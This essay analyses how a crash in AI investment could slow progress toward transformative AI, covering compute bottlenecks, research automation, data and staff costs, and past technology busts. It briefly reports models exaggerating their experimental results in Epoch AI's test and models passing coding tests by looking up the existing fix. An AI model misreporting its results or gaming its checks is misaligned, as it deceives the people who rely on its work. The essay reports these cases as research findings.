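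The disagreement grew out of a debate about the "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without extra hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, examines what it calls one of the strongest objections. The objection is that AI progress needs compute-heavy experiments, so beyond some point extra research labor may achieve nothing unless compute also grows.

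Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a formula:

pace of research = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labor, whether human or AI, and C is experimental compute. Both equal 1 today. The number ρ sets how easily labor and compute can replace each other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of L × C, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is negative, the pace has a ceiling that no amount of labor can raise. The table shows the pace when labor grows twelvefold, with today's pace equal to 1.

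| ρ | Pace with the same compute | Pace with half the compute | Ceiling with the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.4 | none |
| −0.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2 |

Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two lower rows of the table fit these numbers best, which suggests that something other than labor, quite possibly compute, is holding research back. But the productivity figures came from informal polls and interviews. If labor across the whole company had grown only fourfold, the top row would give a pace of 2 and fit just as well.

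In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labor replaces compute, using data from leading labs. Labor could readily replace compute in one version of their formula, but not in the other, which allowed for experiments having to grow with the largest models. An Effective Altruism Forum post on the same question, *Estimating the substitutability between compute and*, describes its own data as patchy and dependent on much guesswork.

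Because of this uncertainty, Ho and Whitfill called for experiments in 2025. For example, a lab could give similar teams different amounts of compute for several months and compare what they discovered.

Until someone runs such a test, the opinions of research staff are a rough substitute. OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If those two losses are equally bad, losing 1% of compute is about as bad as losing 1.4% of headcount. The answers suggest that staff consider compute the scarcer input but would still accept a substantial cut in it to keep the agents.

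Automation could also make research more sensitive to a loss of compute. At a ρ of −0.5, halving compute slows research by 31% when labor is at today's level and by 43% when labor has grown twelvefold. OpenAI similarly warned in September that compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but staff had gained both better agents and more compute, so the record doesn't show which mattered more.

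### What AI can already do in AI research

AI now does a large share of the routine work at the leading labs. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and takes some part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). At OpenAI, the success rate of agents working alone depends heavily on the kind of work:

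| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that serve models | 25% |

These rates are for tasks that staff chose to hand over. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement since March may come from staff choosing different tasks.

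People still supply most of the important ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of the researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

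Choosing which experiments to run matters most when compute is scarce, and AI already does this well in some tests. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same separate coding agent ran every experiment. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. AI models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the result carried over to a lab's real research, the lab could lose more than half of its experimental compute and still learn as much as those experts would have with all of it.

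AI does much worse when it has to invent something. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could find a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method.

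*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports similar weaknesses in an earlier test. Researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars in computing and model credits. The original papers' human authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Within a day the agents had dropped their most ambitious goals, often because of poor or artificial data, and they never fundamentally changed course. They left more than half of their model credits unspent, so more money would not have helped. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches.

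These tests suggest that AI can make better use of limited compute on problems people have already defined, but can't yet replace the people who find new directions. That may change quickly, though. OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to have the same sudden success in deep learning as it had in mathematics. Deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He writes that AI could conceivably produce many fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027".

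### When research could speed itself up

If AI takes over the whole research process, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next improvement. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further gains.

The outcome depends on a number that Davidson calls r:

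r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

If r is 1.5, doubling the research input eventually yields one and a half doublings of efficiency. When r is above 1, each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round needs, so progress accelerates. In Davidson's illustration, this leads to explosive growth within five to eight months of full automation, on the same hardware. When r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

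Estimates of r come from years in which training runs were growing, so they include gains that would be smaller if compute stood still. With Davidson's invented numbers, correcting for this lowers r by about a quarter. He considers the correction minor, but it would lower an r of 1.2, which implies an explosion, to 0.9, which implies a slowdown.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates from current data that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are badly needed.

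METR's investigation at Anthropic gives more support to people who expect acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent speedup, and thought that work done by AI probably accounted for most of it. It also saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would hold Anthropic back significantly over the following 12 months, according to passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. METR wasn't sure of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. It was also studying a company whose compute was still growing, and a bottleneck that METR didn't see might appear if that growth stopped.

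Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, expects that progress could keep accelerating even if training runs don't grow much, because AI is doing more of the research into algorithms. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation for that research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. In response to METR's report, McCandlish wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

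### A crash before or after automation

Automated research would speed up AI with or without a crash, so its speed alone doesn't cancel the delay. Measuring the delay means comparing a lab that loses half its chips with the same lab, using the same automated researchers, with all its chips. Automation reduces the delay mainly by shortening the time left before transformative AI, because less delay can then accumulate from a slower pace.

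Automated researchers also need chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A thousand researchers at that rate would use $600 million worth, a little over 1% of the company's planned compute spending for 2026. OpenAI could easily keep spending that much in a crash. But median use rose 62% in one month, so agents may soon need chips that experiments would otherwise use. Once AI does all the research, halving a lab's chips halves both its labor and its experimental compute. In the formula above, this halves the pace of research, whatever the value of ρ.

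The next table uses a hypothetical lab to show how timing affects the delay. The lab needs two years at today's pace to automate its research. Transformative AI then requires another four years of work at today's pace, but the automated lab works four times as fast and finishes in one. A crash permanently cuts the lab's compute to half of what it had planned. This slows research by 31% before automation (the formula's result when ρ is −0.5) and by 50% afterwards.

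| When the lab loses half its compute | Arrival without a crash | Arrival with a crash | Causal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 years | 4.9 years | 1.9 years |
| When automation is complete | 3 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Six months after automation | 3 years | 3.5 years | 6 months |
| Now, and automation never speeds up research | 6 years | 8.7 years | 2.7 years |

A crash now would delay this lab by almost two years, partly because it would postpone automation. The same cut six months after automation would delay the lab by only six months, even though it would slow research more. At that stage, the lab would need no new chips as long as it could keep the ones it had.

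*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes deliberately slowing AI by limiting the share of compute that AI companies use to make models more capable. It estimates, from a forecast of actual labs, that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this work, so the cap would immediately remove more than three quarters of that research compute, probably a harsher cut than most crashes would cause in their first year.

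Larsen and Dean call the estimate rough, and it isn't a forecast of what a crash would do. Under their cap, a company's total compute could keep growing, and its research compute would grow with it, whereas after a crash the total might stop growing for years. They also expect an intelligence explosion fairly soon, which leaves little time for a slower pace to cause a long delay.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a one-off loss of compute delays a lab less than the size of the loss suggests. If a lab's effective compute grows 30-fold a year, suddenly losing half of it would put the lab less than three months behind, provided growth then continued at the same rate.

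Forecasts of when AI will automate research differ enough to change whether automation could make up for lost compute. Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and possibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If either date is right, and a crash in early 2027 took two years to slow the growth of compute, the shortage would begin after research was automated and might delay transformative AI by months. If AI remains as poor at inventing new methods as it was in Epoch AI's test, the shortage would begin while people were still doing the most important research, and could delay transformative AI by years.

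## Whether training data and research staff would suffer

A lab that kept all its chips through a crash would still need experts to write many of the problems its models train on, and researchers to decide which experiments to run. The reader who questioned Mowshowitz's forecast of a slight slowdown worried about the experts, because people who know more than the best models are expensive to hire.

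### What labs buy from people

In pretraining, a model learns from existing text that nobody has to label. Labs pay for human work mainly at later stages. They buy problems with solutions from experts, and pay doctors, lawyers and scientists to grade models' answers. They also buy reinforcement learning environments, such as a working copy of Excel or Slack where a model can practice office tasks. SemiAnalysis points out that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months all its gains came from these later stages.

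Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and at start-ups that build environments. From their account, a spreadsheet task might go through these steps:

1. An engineer builds a copy of the spreadsheet program. An expert writes a task, such as making a table of revenue by region, and a reference solution.
2. Another expert tries the task without seeing the solution, to confirm that it is possible. Testers look for ways a model could score well without doing the work.
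3. The model attempts the task, perhaps 64 or 128 times.
4. A program compares each result with the reference solution. If the task has no single right answer, another language model can score the attempts against written criteria.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the successful strategies more likely. The lab may also save the best attempts as worked examples for other models to imitate.

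The model learns by comparing its attempts, so it needs some that succeed and some that fail. If it solves a task a fraction p of the time, the chance that n attempts include both is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a task 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success to learn from in 64 attempts. If it solves the task only 0.1% of the time, the chance is 6%, and most of the computing is wasted. Tasks also become too easy, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

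As models improve, fewer people can write problems that are hard enough and know the right answers. ForkLog reports that labs could once rely on people with a student's knowledge but now recruit professionals from organizations such as NASA. About 20% of contractors at the supplier Labelbox earned more than $90 an hour, and the company expected rates for top experts to reach $150 to $250 within 18 months. By October 2026, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers and $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Most tasks cost labs between $200 and $2,000, which covers at most five hours of a lawyer's work at $400 an hour.

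### Whether labs could still afford it

OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025. That is about 3% of its total spending that year, which Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* puts at $34 billion. Estimates for Anthropic differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a report that it had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts its actual 2025 spending at only tens of millions of dollars, probably growing three- to fivefold into 2026.

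The table compares these figures with what each lab spent on research compute. The OpenAI compute figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. The Anthropic compute figure is twice the half-year estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and that estimate also includes the company's own use of its models.

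| Lab | Human-made data | Research compute | Data as a share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $1bn | over $9bn | about 11% |
| Anthropic, 2026, higher estimate | $1bn | about $12bn | 8% |
| Anthropic, 2026, lower estimate | under $0.5bn | about $12bn | about 4% at most |

*Feeding the machine* reports larger, rough estimates that labs spent over $10 billion on such data in 2025, with nearly all of the spending coming from about five companies. That would average close to $2 billion each, twice what OpenAI planned, so the estimates may be too high or may count more kinds of work. Even $10 billion is about what Anthropic now spends on compute every three months, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

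At these prices, cutting data spending would do little to help a lab short of cash. If Anthropic spends $1 billion a year on data, halving that would pay for less than five days of its compute. The company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and has since raised at least $91 billion more. OpenAI is in a weaker position, but its whole 2025 data budget would cover only about eight days of its recent operating losses.

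Data may also become cheaper relative to chips. In 2025, OpenAI expected to spend $8 billion a year on experts and environments by 2030, which implies growth of about 50% a year, while its compute spending has been tripling annually. However, experts' pay has risen since that forecast.

Buying worse data to save money could also waste computing power. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute on each task. If 90% of $1,000 tasks teach the model something but only 50% of $200 tasks do, each useful task costs about $3,800 with the better tasks and $5,200 with the cheap ones, including compute. Mechanize has an interest in making this argument, but the argument holds for any lab whose chips are scarce. If demand for AI had collapsed and chips were idle, the compute would cost the lab almost nothing extra, and the cheap tasks would be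 the better buy.

A lab might still cut data first because it can do so quickly. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon a total of at least $224.5 billion over the next decade for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. Data contracts are much smaller, often worth hundreds of thousands or a few million dollars a quarter. A finance chief who has to save cash before the quarter ends can decline to renew them, even if that saves little and hurts research later.

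### Suppliers that depend on a few labs

Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. The Information found that about 91% of that money came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a few of these companies stopped buying, Mercor would lose most of its income.

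Data suppliers can lose customers quickly. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a cyberattack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, as 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. In 2025 OpenAI and Google left another supplier, Scale AI, after Meta bought a stake in it. According to AllMind AI, they didn't want a competitor to learn what they were researching. Scale had already missed its revenue and profit targets in 2024. Labs have cut their spending on such suppliers from time to time, and Palazzolo, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, considers the suppliers important but not absolutely crucial.

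Still, these companies should survive a slump better than the neoclouds. A neocloud owes interest on the loans for its chips even when nobody rents them, whereas Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors and presumably pays them less when it has less work for them. Contractors would bear most of the losses from a fall in orders. Scale's rival Surge AI grew to more than $1 billion in annual revenue while making a profit and without outside investors.

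Mercor also raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation on November 10, 2026, five days after one of the worst days of the autumn sell-off, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Mercor had been seeking money at that valuation since July, so the deal is weaker evidence of investors' confidence than it looks. But no investors backed out, and the final sum was 50% more than the original target.

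If a supplier failed, labs could buy from another one or do the work themselves. They were already bringing more of it in-house to avoid suppliers' profit margins and keep their plans secret. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. A lab that lost a good supplier might therefore get the same number of tasks within weeks but need much longer to restore their quality.

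### What models can do for themselves

Automatic checking has replaced human graders most successfully in mathematics and coding. A program can compare a number with the right answer or run tests on code, so a lab can score millions of attempts without people grading them. The successful attempts also become training examples that no person had to write.

But a person usually still has to decide what counts as success. Many pieces of code can pass the same tests, and some are much better designed than others. Models also pass tests without solving the problem, for example by looking up a later version of the code that contains the fix. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a task resistant to such cheating. Companies have used AI to copy websites quickly, but a researcher complained that many of the copies are too buggy to be useful. Labs also worry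 that contractors will secretly use a language model to write the tasks they are paid to write themselves.

AI has also done poorly in direct tests of this kind of work. OpenAI's agents still fail at most jobs that involve building environments, and METR did not find the evaluations that models designed useful. Writing an evaluation is much like writing a training task, since both need a hard problem and a reliable way to score it.

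Labs are spending more on people to produce training data, which suggests that models cannot yet do this work well. The Information reported that the AI-training business of Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, grew from an annual rate of $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion within months. Contrary Research notes that human data work has changed at each stage of AI training without disappearing. Labs now need fewer simple labels and more hard problems. A lab that lost its experts in a crash could keep training on code and mathematics, but would struggle to improve its models at legal or medical work.

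### Researchers who are paid in shares

Research staff cost labs much more than data. Epoch AI found that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $180 million on compute in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $192 million on compute in the first half of that year. American labs pay a large part of their staff costs in shares. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of share-based pay in the first half of 2026, about a quarter as much as it spent on compute.

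That figure left out Anthropic's restricted stock units, which give employees shares if they stay long enough, usually four years, and the company goes public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that, including these, the company had another $26.8 billion of share-based pay still to record in its accounts. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so this averages roughly $5 million each, though researchers probably get much more.

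If the share price halved, those promises would lose half their value, and staff would have less reason to stay. Anthropic could make up the loss by granting about $13.4 billion of new shares. If the company were then worth $750 billion, half its value at the IPO, this would dilute its other shareholders by less than 2%. It also has plenty of cash it could pay instead. Many longer-serving employees would still be rich, since $750 billion is about 12 times what investors thought Anthropic was worth in March 2025, $61.5 billion. Recent hires, who received their shares at high prices, would lose the most.

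OpenAI would find it harder to keep its researchers if the bubble burst. It had set aside about $20 billion in extra shares through 2030 to keep and attract them. It has also put off its IPO, so staff have fewer chances to sell their shares. Rivals with more cash could hire them away, as Meta has reportedly tried to do with offers above $100 million. Losing them could set OpenAI back by months as teams broke up and projects changed hands. It would slow the whole field much less, because most of these people would keep working on AI, often at another frontier lab.

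A crash that hit every lab at once would leave researchers with fewer places to work. Start-ups would close, and surviving companies could hire their staff for less, as happened after the dot-com bust. Newer labs such as Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI would be especially exposed because they depend on investors. If they closed, the field would lose some variety in its research, because people who had left a large lab to try a different approach might have to return and work on its plans. Some wealthy employees who had planned to retire might keep working if their shares lost most of their value.

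A hiring freeze would probably hurt a frontier lab more than departures would. When Anthropic was smaller than it is now, *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimated that staff numbers were growing 2.4-fold a year there, twofold at OpenAI and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. If a lab planned to double its research staff in a year but froze hiring instead, it would end the year with half as many researchers as planned. Under the formula for labor and compute with a ρ of −0.5, its research would then run 31% slower. However, many of the planned hires would have been in sales or support, and AI agents can already do some of the researchers' routine work.

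### Months and years

Cuts to data contracts could appear within a quarter, but models would not get worse right away, because labs could keep using the tasks they already had. A task stops being worth much once a model succeeds at it 70% of the time. OpenAI's agents went from 13% to 35% success on research tasks of four to eight hours in seven months. If their odds of success kept improving at that rate, they would reach 70% about 15 months after they were at 13%. A model that trains on a task should master it sooner, so a lab that stopped buying data might have from a few months to a year before the shortage slowed it down, and a little longer if its models were improving slowly for other reasons.

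Researchers could start leaving within months too, as soon as they saw what their next batch of shares was worth. A lab with cash could respond just as fast with a new grant. People hired from failed start-ups would take perhaps half a year to become productive, since they would have to learn how the lab works.

A drop in new researchers would take far longer to matter. Students who saw AI companies laying people off in 2027 might choose another field, but someone who started a five-year doctorate that autumn wouldn't have finished until 2032. Losing those students would hardly delay transformative AI if it were otherwise due in 2030. It could add to the delay if the expected date were around 2045, provided that AI research still needs people by then and that students stay away long after investors have come back.

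## What earlier busts did to technology

Investors have often lost fortunes on technologies that went on improving after the crash. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pastor and Veronesi (2009) explain how a technology's success can bring down stock prices. While a new technology is used on a small scale, investors can limit their risk by also owning shares in other industries. If the technology succeeds, most of the economy comes to depend on it, and investors can no longer avoid the risk. They then demand a higher return, so prices fall. Pastor and Veronesi found support for this in the spread of American railroads from 1830 to 1861 and of the internet from 1992 to 2005.

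### Railways and fiber

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko told Transformer that the British railway mania of the 1840s was the largest technology bubble in history relative to the size of the economy. Railway companies underestimated how much their lines would cost and how long they would take to build, and expected revenue far too soon. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two thirds of their 1845 value. But Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway by then, up from about 2,000 in 1844, because companies kept building lines they had planned during the boom.

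Nearly all the finished lines were used. Fares covered the running costs, even where they could never repay the investors. The crash also spared the major banks, so it did fairly little harm to the rest of the economy. The American railroad boom of the 1860s and 1870s ended much worse, in the panic of 1873 and a global depression. The historian Margaret O'Mara told Transformer that the way AI companies now invest in one another reminds her of that boom.

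Odlyzko separates the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s from the telecom bubble that accompanied it. Internet start-ups had enormous share prices but built little. Telecom companies spent far more on physical assets, mainly fiber-optic cable, because nearly everyone believed that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year when it was only doubling. A company that built for three years of tenfold growth would have had 1,000 times its original capacity when its customers needed eight times. Demand would have taken ten years to grow that much.

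The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90% or more of their peak value. US telecom companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003, and twenty years later they were still spending less than in 2000.

The internet recovered much sooner than its investors did. Google went public in 2004, YouTube launched in 2005, and Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* points out that new companies could buy fiber at bargain prices. The fall in spending did little harm because the telecom companies had already built far more than people needed. In autumn 2026, by contrast, AI developers' customers wanted more computing power than anyone could supply.

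### When AI lost its funding

AI research has had its own busts, which researchers call AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen short of its promises, and the government soon stopped funding AI research at most universities. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA also became less willing to fund open-ended AI research. Large-scale funding returned about ten years later. By then companies had begun to use expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and Japan had launched an ambitious national AI project that worried other governments.

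The second AI winter began in 1987, when the market for Lisp machines collapsed. These were expensive computers built for AI programs, and cheaper general-purpose machines had caught up. Expert systems had also proved hard to maintain, and DARPA cut its AI funding again. Investment didn't surge again until after 2012, when a neural network trained on two video-game graphics cards won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

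The recoveries of ten and twenty-five years are weaker evidence for a long delay than they seem. Funders left because the technology had disappointed them, so some of the slow progress that followed would have happened anyway. Some of the most important ideas also date from the years of low funding or just before them. Researchers popularized backpropagation, which is still used to train neural networks, in 1986, and others published the LSTM design in 1997. These methods needed far more computing power than anyone had at the time, and extra research grants in 1990 could not have bought it.

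Computers kept improving through both AI winters because people buying office computers and video games paid for the chips that AI researchers later used. That protection is weaker now, because Nvidia earns most of its money from AI datacenters. If AI spending collapsed, chip designers would have less money and less reason to develop the next generation. If chips then became 15% more cost-effective each year instead of 30%, after three years a fixed budget would buy about 30% less computing power than it would have at the old rate. This would add to the delay from the fall in spending.

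### Nvidia in 2022

Nvidia's shares fell by about 60% between January and October 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and released ChatGPT in November. Nvidia's shares had passed their old peak by May 2023, seven months after their low.

This is the most recent example of AI progress continuing through a large fall in prices, but it is weak evidence about what a lack of money would do, because AI developers never had to manage with less. Interest rates were rising, and Nvidia's sales of gaming chips fell 27% in the financial year that ended in January 2023, but its sales to datacenters rose 41%.

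### Research in the Great Depression

The Great Depression is a much harsher test, because investment stayed low for years. Yet *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003) argues that American technology advanced faster from 1929 to 1941 than in any comparable period. Field uses total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. This productivity rises when people find better techniques or organize work better.

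The choice of years affects the result. The economist John Kendrick had found slower productivity growth in the 1930s than in the 1920s, but he measured only up to 1937, when 14% of workers were still unemployed. Productivity usually looks poor in a slump because companies leave machines idle. Field therefore compares 1929 with 1941, when unemployment had fallen below 10% and the United States had done only a small part of its war production.

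In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) dispute Field's ranking. They argue that Kendrick's data, which Field used, credited technology with too much of the growth that came from workers becoming better educated. The table gives both sets of estimates for yearly productivity growth, which cover slightly different parts of the economy.

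| Period | Field | Bakker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 2.02% | |
| 1929–1941 | 2.31% | 1.86% |
| 1941–1948 | 1.29% | |
| 1948–1960 | | 1.98% |
| 1960–1973 | | 2.21% |

According to the newer figures, productivity grew faster in the 1930s than its 1899–1941 average of 1.3% a year, although the decade was not the century's best for technology. Both the older and newer estimates contradict the idea that a long financial slump must stop technical progress.

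Much of this progress didn't depend on private investors taking new risks, though. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), Field gives three main causes. Factories finished switching from steam-age layouts to small electric motors, a change they had mostly made in the 1920s. Governments built highways, bridges, airports and dams. Companies spent more on research, and the research staff of American manufacturers grew from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940.

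The growth after 1933 works out at about 14% a year. This was at least as fast as during much of the 1920s boom, when industrial labs more than doubled their scientists and engineers in six years, according to Works in Progress' *The rise and fall of the American R&D lab*. It would still be slow for a frontier AI lab, where staff numbers have been doubling in a year or less. The 1930s show that research can continue through a slump, but not that it can keep growing as fast as AI research has recently.

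Patent data are less encouraging than staff numbers. In *Innovation lessons from the 1930s* (2008), Nicholas finds that patent applications from companies with research labs grew much more slowly in the 1930s than in the 1920s. They also tended to follow the economy's rises and falls about a year later. Many executives preferred to wait until they felt more certain about the future.

In April 1930, a scientist at the chemical company DuPont recorded the discovery of neoprene, a synthetic rubber. DuPont's sales fell by about 15% that year, but it increased research spending to turn the discovery into a product. Scientists were easy to hire and raw materials were cheap, which kept the cost down. By 1939 every car and airplane made in the United States had neoprene parts.

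The crash of 1929 didn't turn investors against invention in particular. Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, studied how the stock market valued companies' patentable inventions between 1910 and 1939. Better inventions had helped drive the boom of the late 1920s, but the crash didn't greatly change the value of companies' knowledge relative to their factories and machines. Companies went on to accumulate many influential patents in the recovery, so the crash was a poor guide to technology's prospects.

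### Who stops inventing

A bust can change who does the research even if the total amount of research doesn't fall. About 70% of American patents in the 1920s belonged to independent inventors, who worked outside companies and often raised money locally. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) compares counties where many banks suspended business during the Depression with less affected counties in the same state. The two groups had followed similar trends before the crisis, but afterwards independent patenting fell 13% more in the harder-hit counties, and the gap lasted 70 years.

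Large companies in the same places filed relatively more patents. The increase came partly from young and inexperienced inventors, the group that had the most trouble continuing alone. Babina and colleagues suggest that companies hired inventors who could no longer work independently. The decline in independent patenting was also concentrated among lower-quality patents, so the country's output of useful technology fell less than its patent count.

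Later research finds a similar divide between companies with their own money and companies that depend on investors. *Financing innovation and growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) found that cash flow and money raised by selling shares had significant effects on research spending at young American high-tech companies, but not at mature ones. The effects were large enough that the greater supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s boom in research and development.

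If easy money can cause most of a research boom, a shortage of money could presumably end one. Such a boom isn't necessarily wasteful. *Kindleberger Cycles* (Morck, 2021) points out that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they normally do too little of it, and a mania may help make up the difference. Large established companies are less exposed to booms and busts because, according to *Financing R&D and Innovation* (Hall and Lerner, 2009), they prefer to pay for research from their own funds and manage their cash so that they can.

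More recent evidence comes from venture capital, which funds young companies before they can sell shares to the public. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) matched four decades of venture deals with 2.68 million US patents. In recessions, investors made 30% fewer early-stage deals and put 39% less money into them. They made about as many late-stage deals as before. The money in late-stage deals may also have fallen, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

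In recessions, the chance that an early-stage company's patent would be among the 1% most cited by other patents also fell, from roughly 3% to about 2%. Howell and colleagues looked for signs that individual companies were becoming less inventive and found none. Instead, investors were apparently choosing safer companies that could earn money sooner, and keeping more of their cash for companies they already owned.

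The decline seems to have come more from a shortage of money than of good ideas. Biotechnology, whose products take years to reach customers, lost at least as large a share of its deals as consumer goods did. Patents held up better at companies that had raised money in the six months before a recession, presumably because those companies didn't need to raise more so soon. A lab that raised money just before a crash, as Anthropic did when it listed its shares, might be similarly protected.

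The frontier labs are hard to place in these studies. OpenAI is young and loses money, like the companies whose research fell. But venture capitalists would class it as a late-stage company, and those held up well. It also needs far more money than any company in the data, and no late-stage investor in past recessions had to decide whether to cover losses of more than $10 billion a quarter. Alphabet and Microsoft more clearly fit the pattern of mature companies.

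The findings are more worrying for unusual research directions. If transformative AI comes from scaling up and improving current methods, losing early-stage start-ups might cause little delay. If it needs an idea that the large labs are neglecting, the delay could be longer, and nobody would know what had been lost. In *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, the later version of the paper, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) find that the pattern comes mainly from start-up hubs. Many new AI companies are in one such hub, the San Francisco Bay Area.

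### What an AI crash would leave behind

Railway builders left behind routes that people still use. Fiber wears out sooner, but much of its cost goes into digging trenches and laying ducts, which last for decades and can hold new cable. Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, doubts that AI datacenters will be as useful. Companies build them to last perhaps three to five years. Their chips are good at the mathematics behind AI but inefficient at most other work. Many datacenters are also in remote places, where land and power are cheap.

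Chips lose value because heavy use wears them out and newer chips do the same work for less money. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, a new one gives almost three times as much computing power per dollar as one bought four years earlier. Old chips can still earn money while computing power is scarce, but after a crash caused by weak demand, many might not earn enough to cover their electricity.

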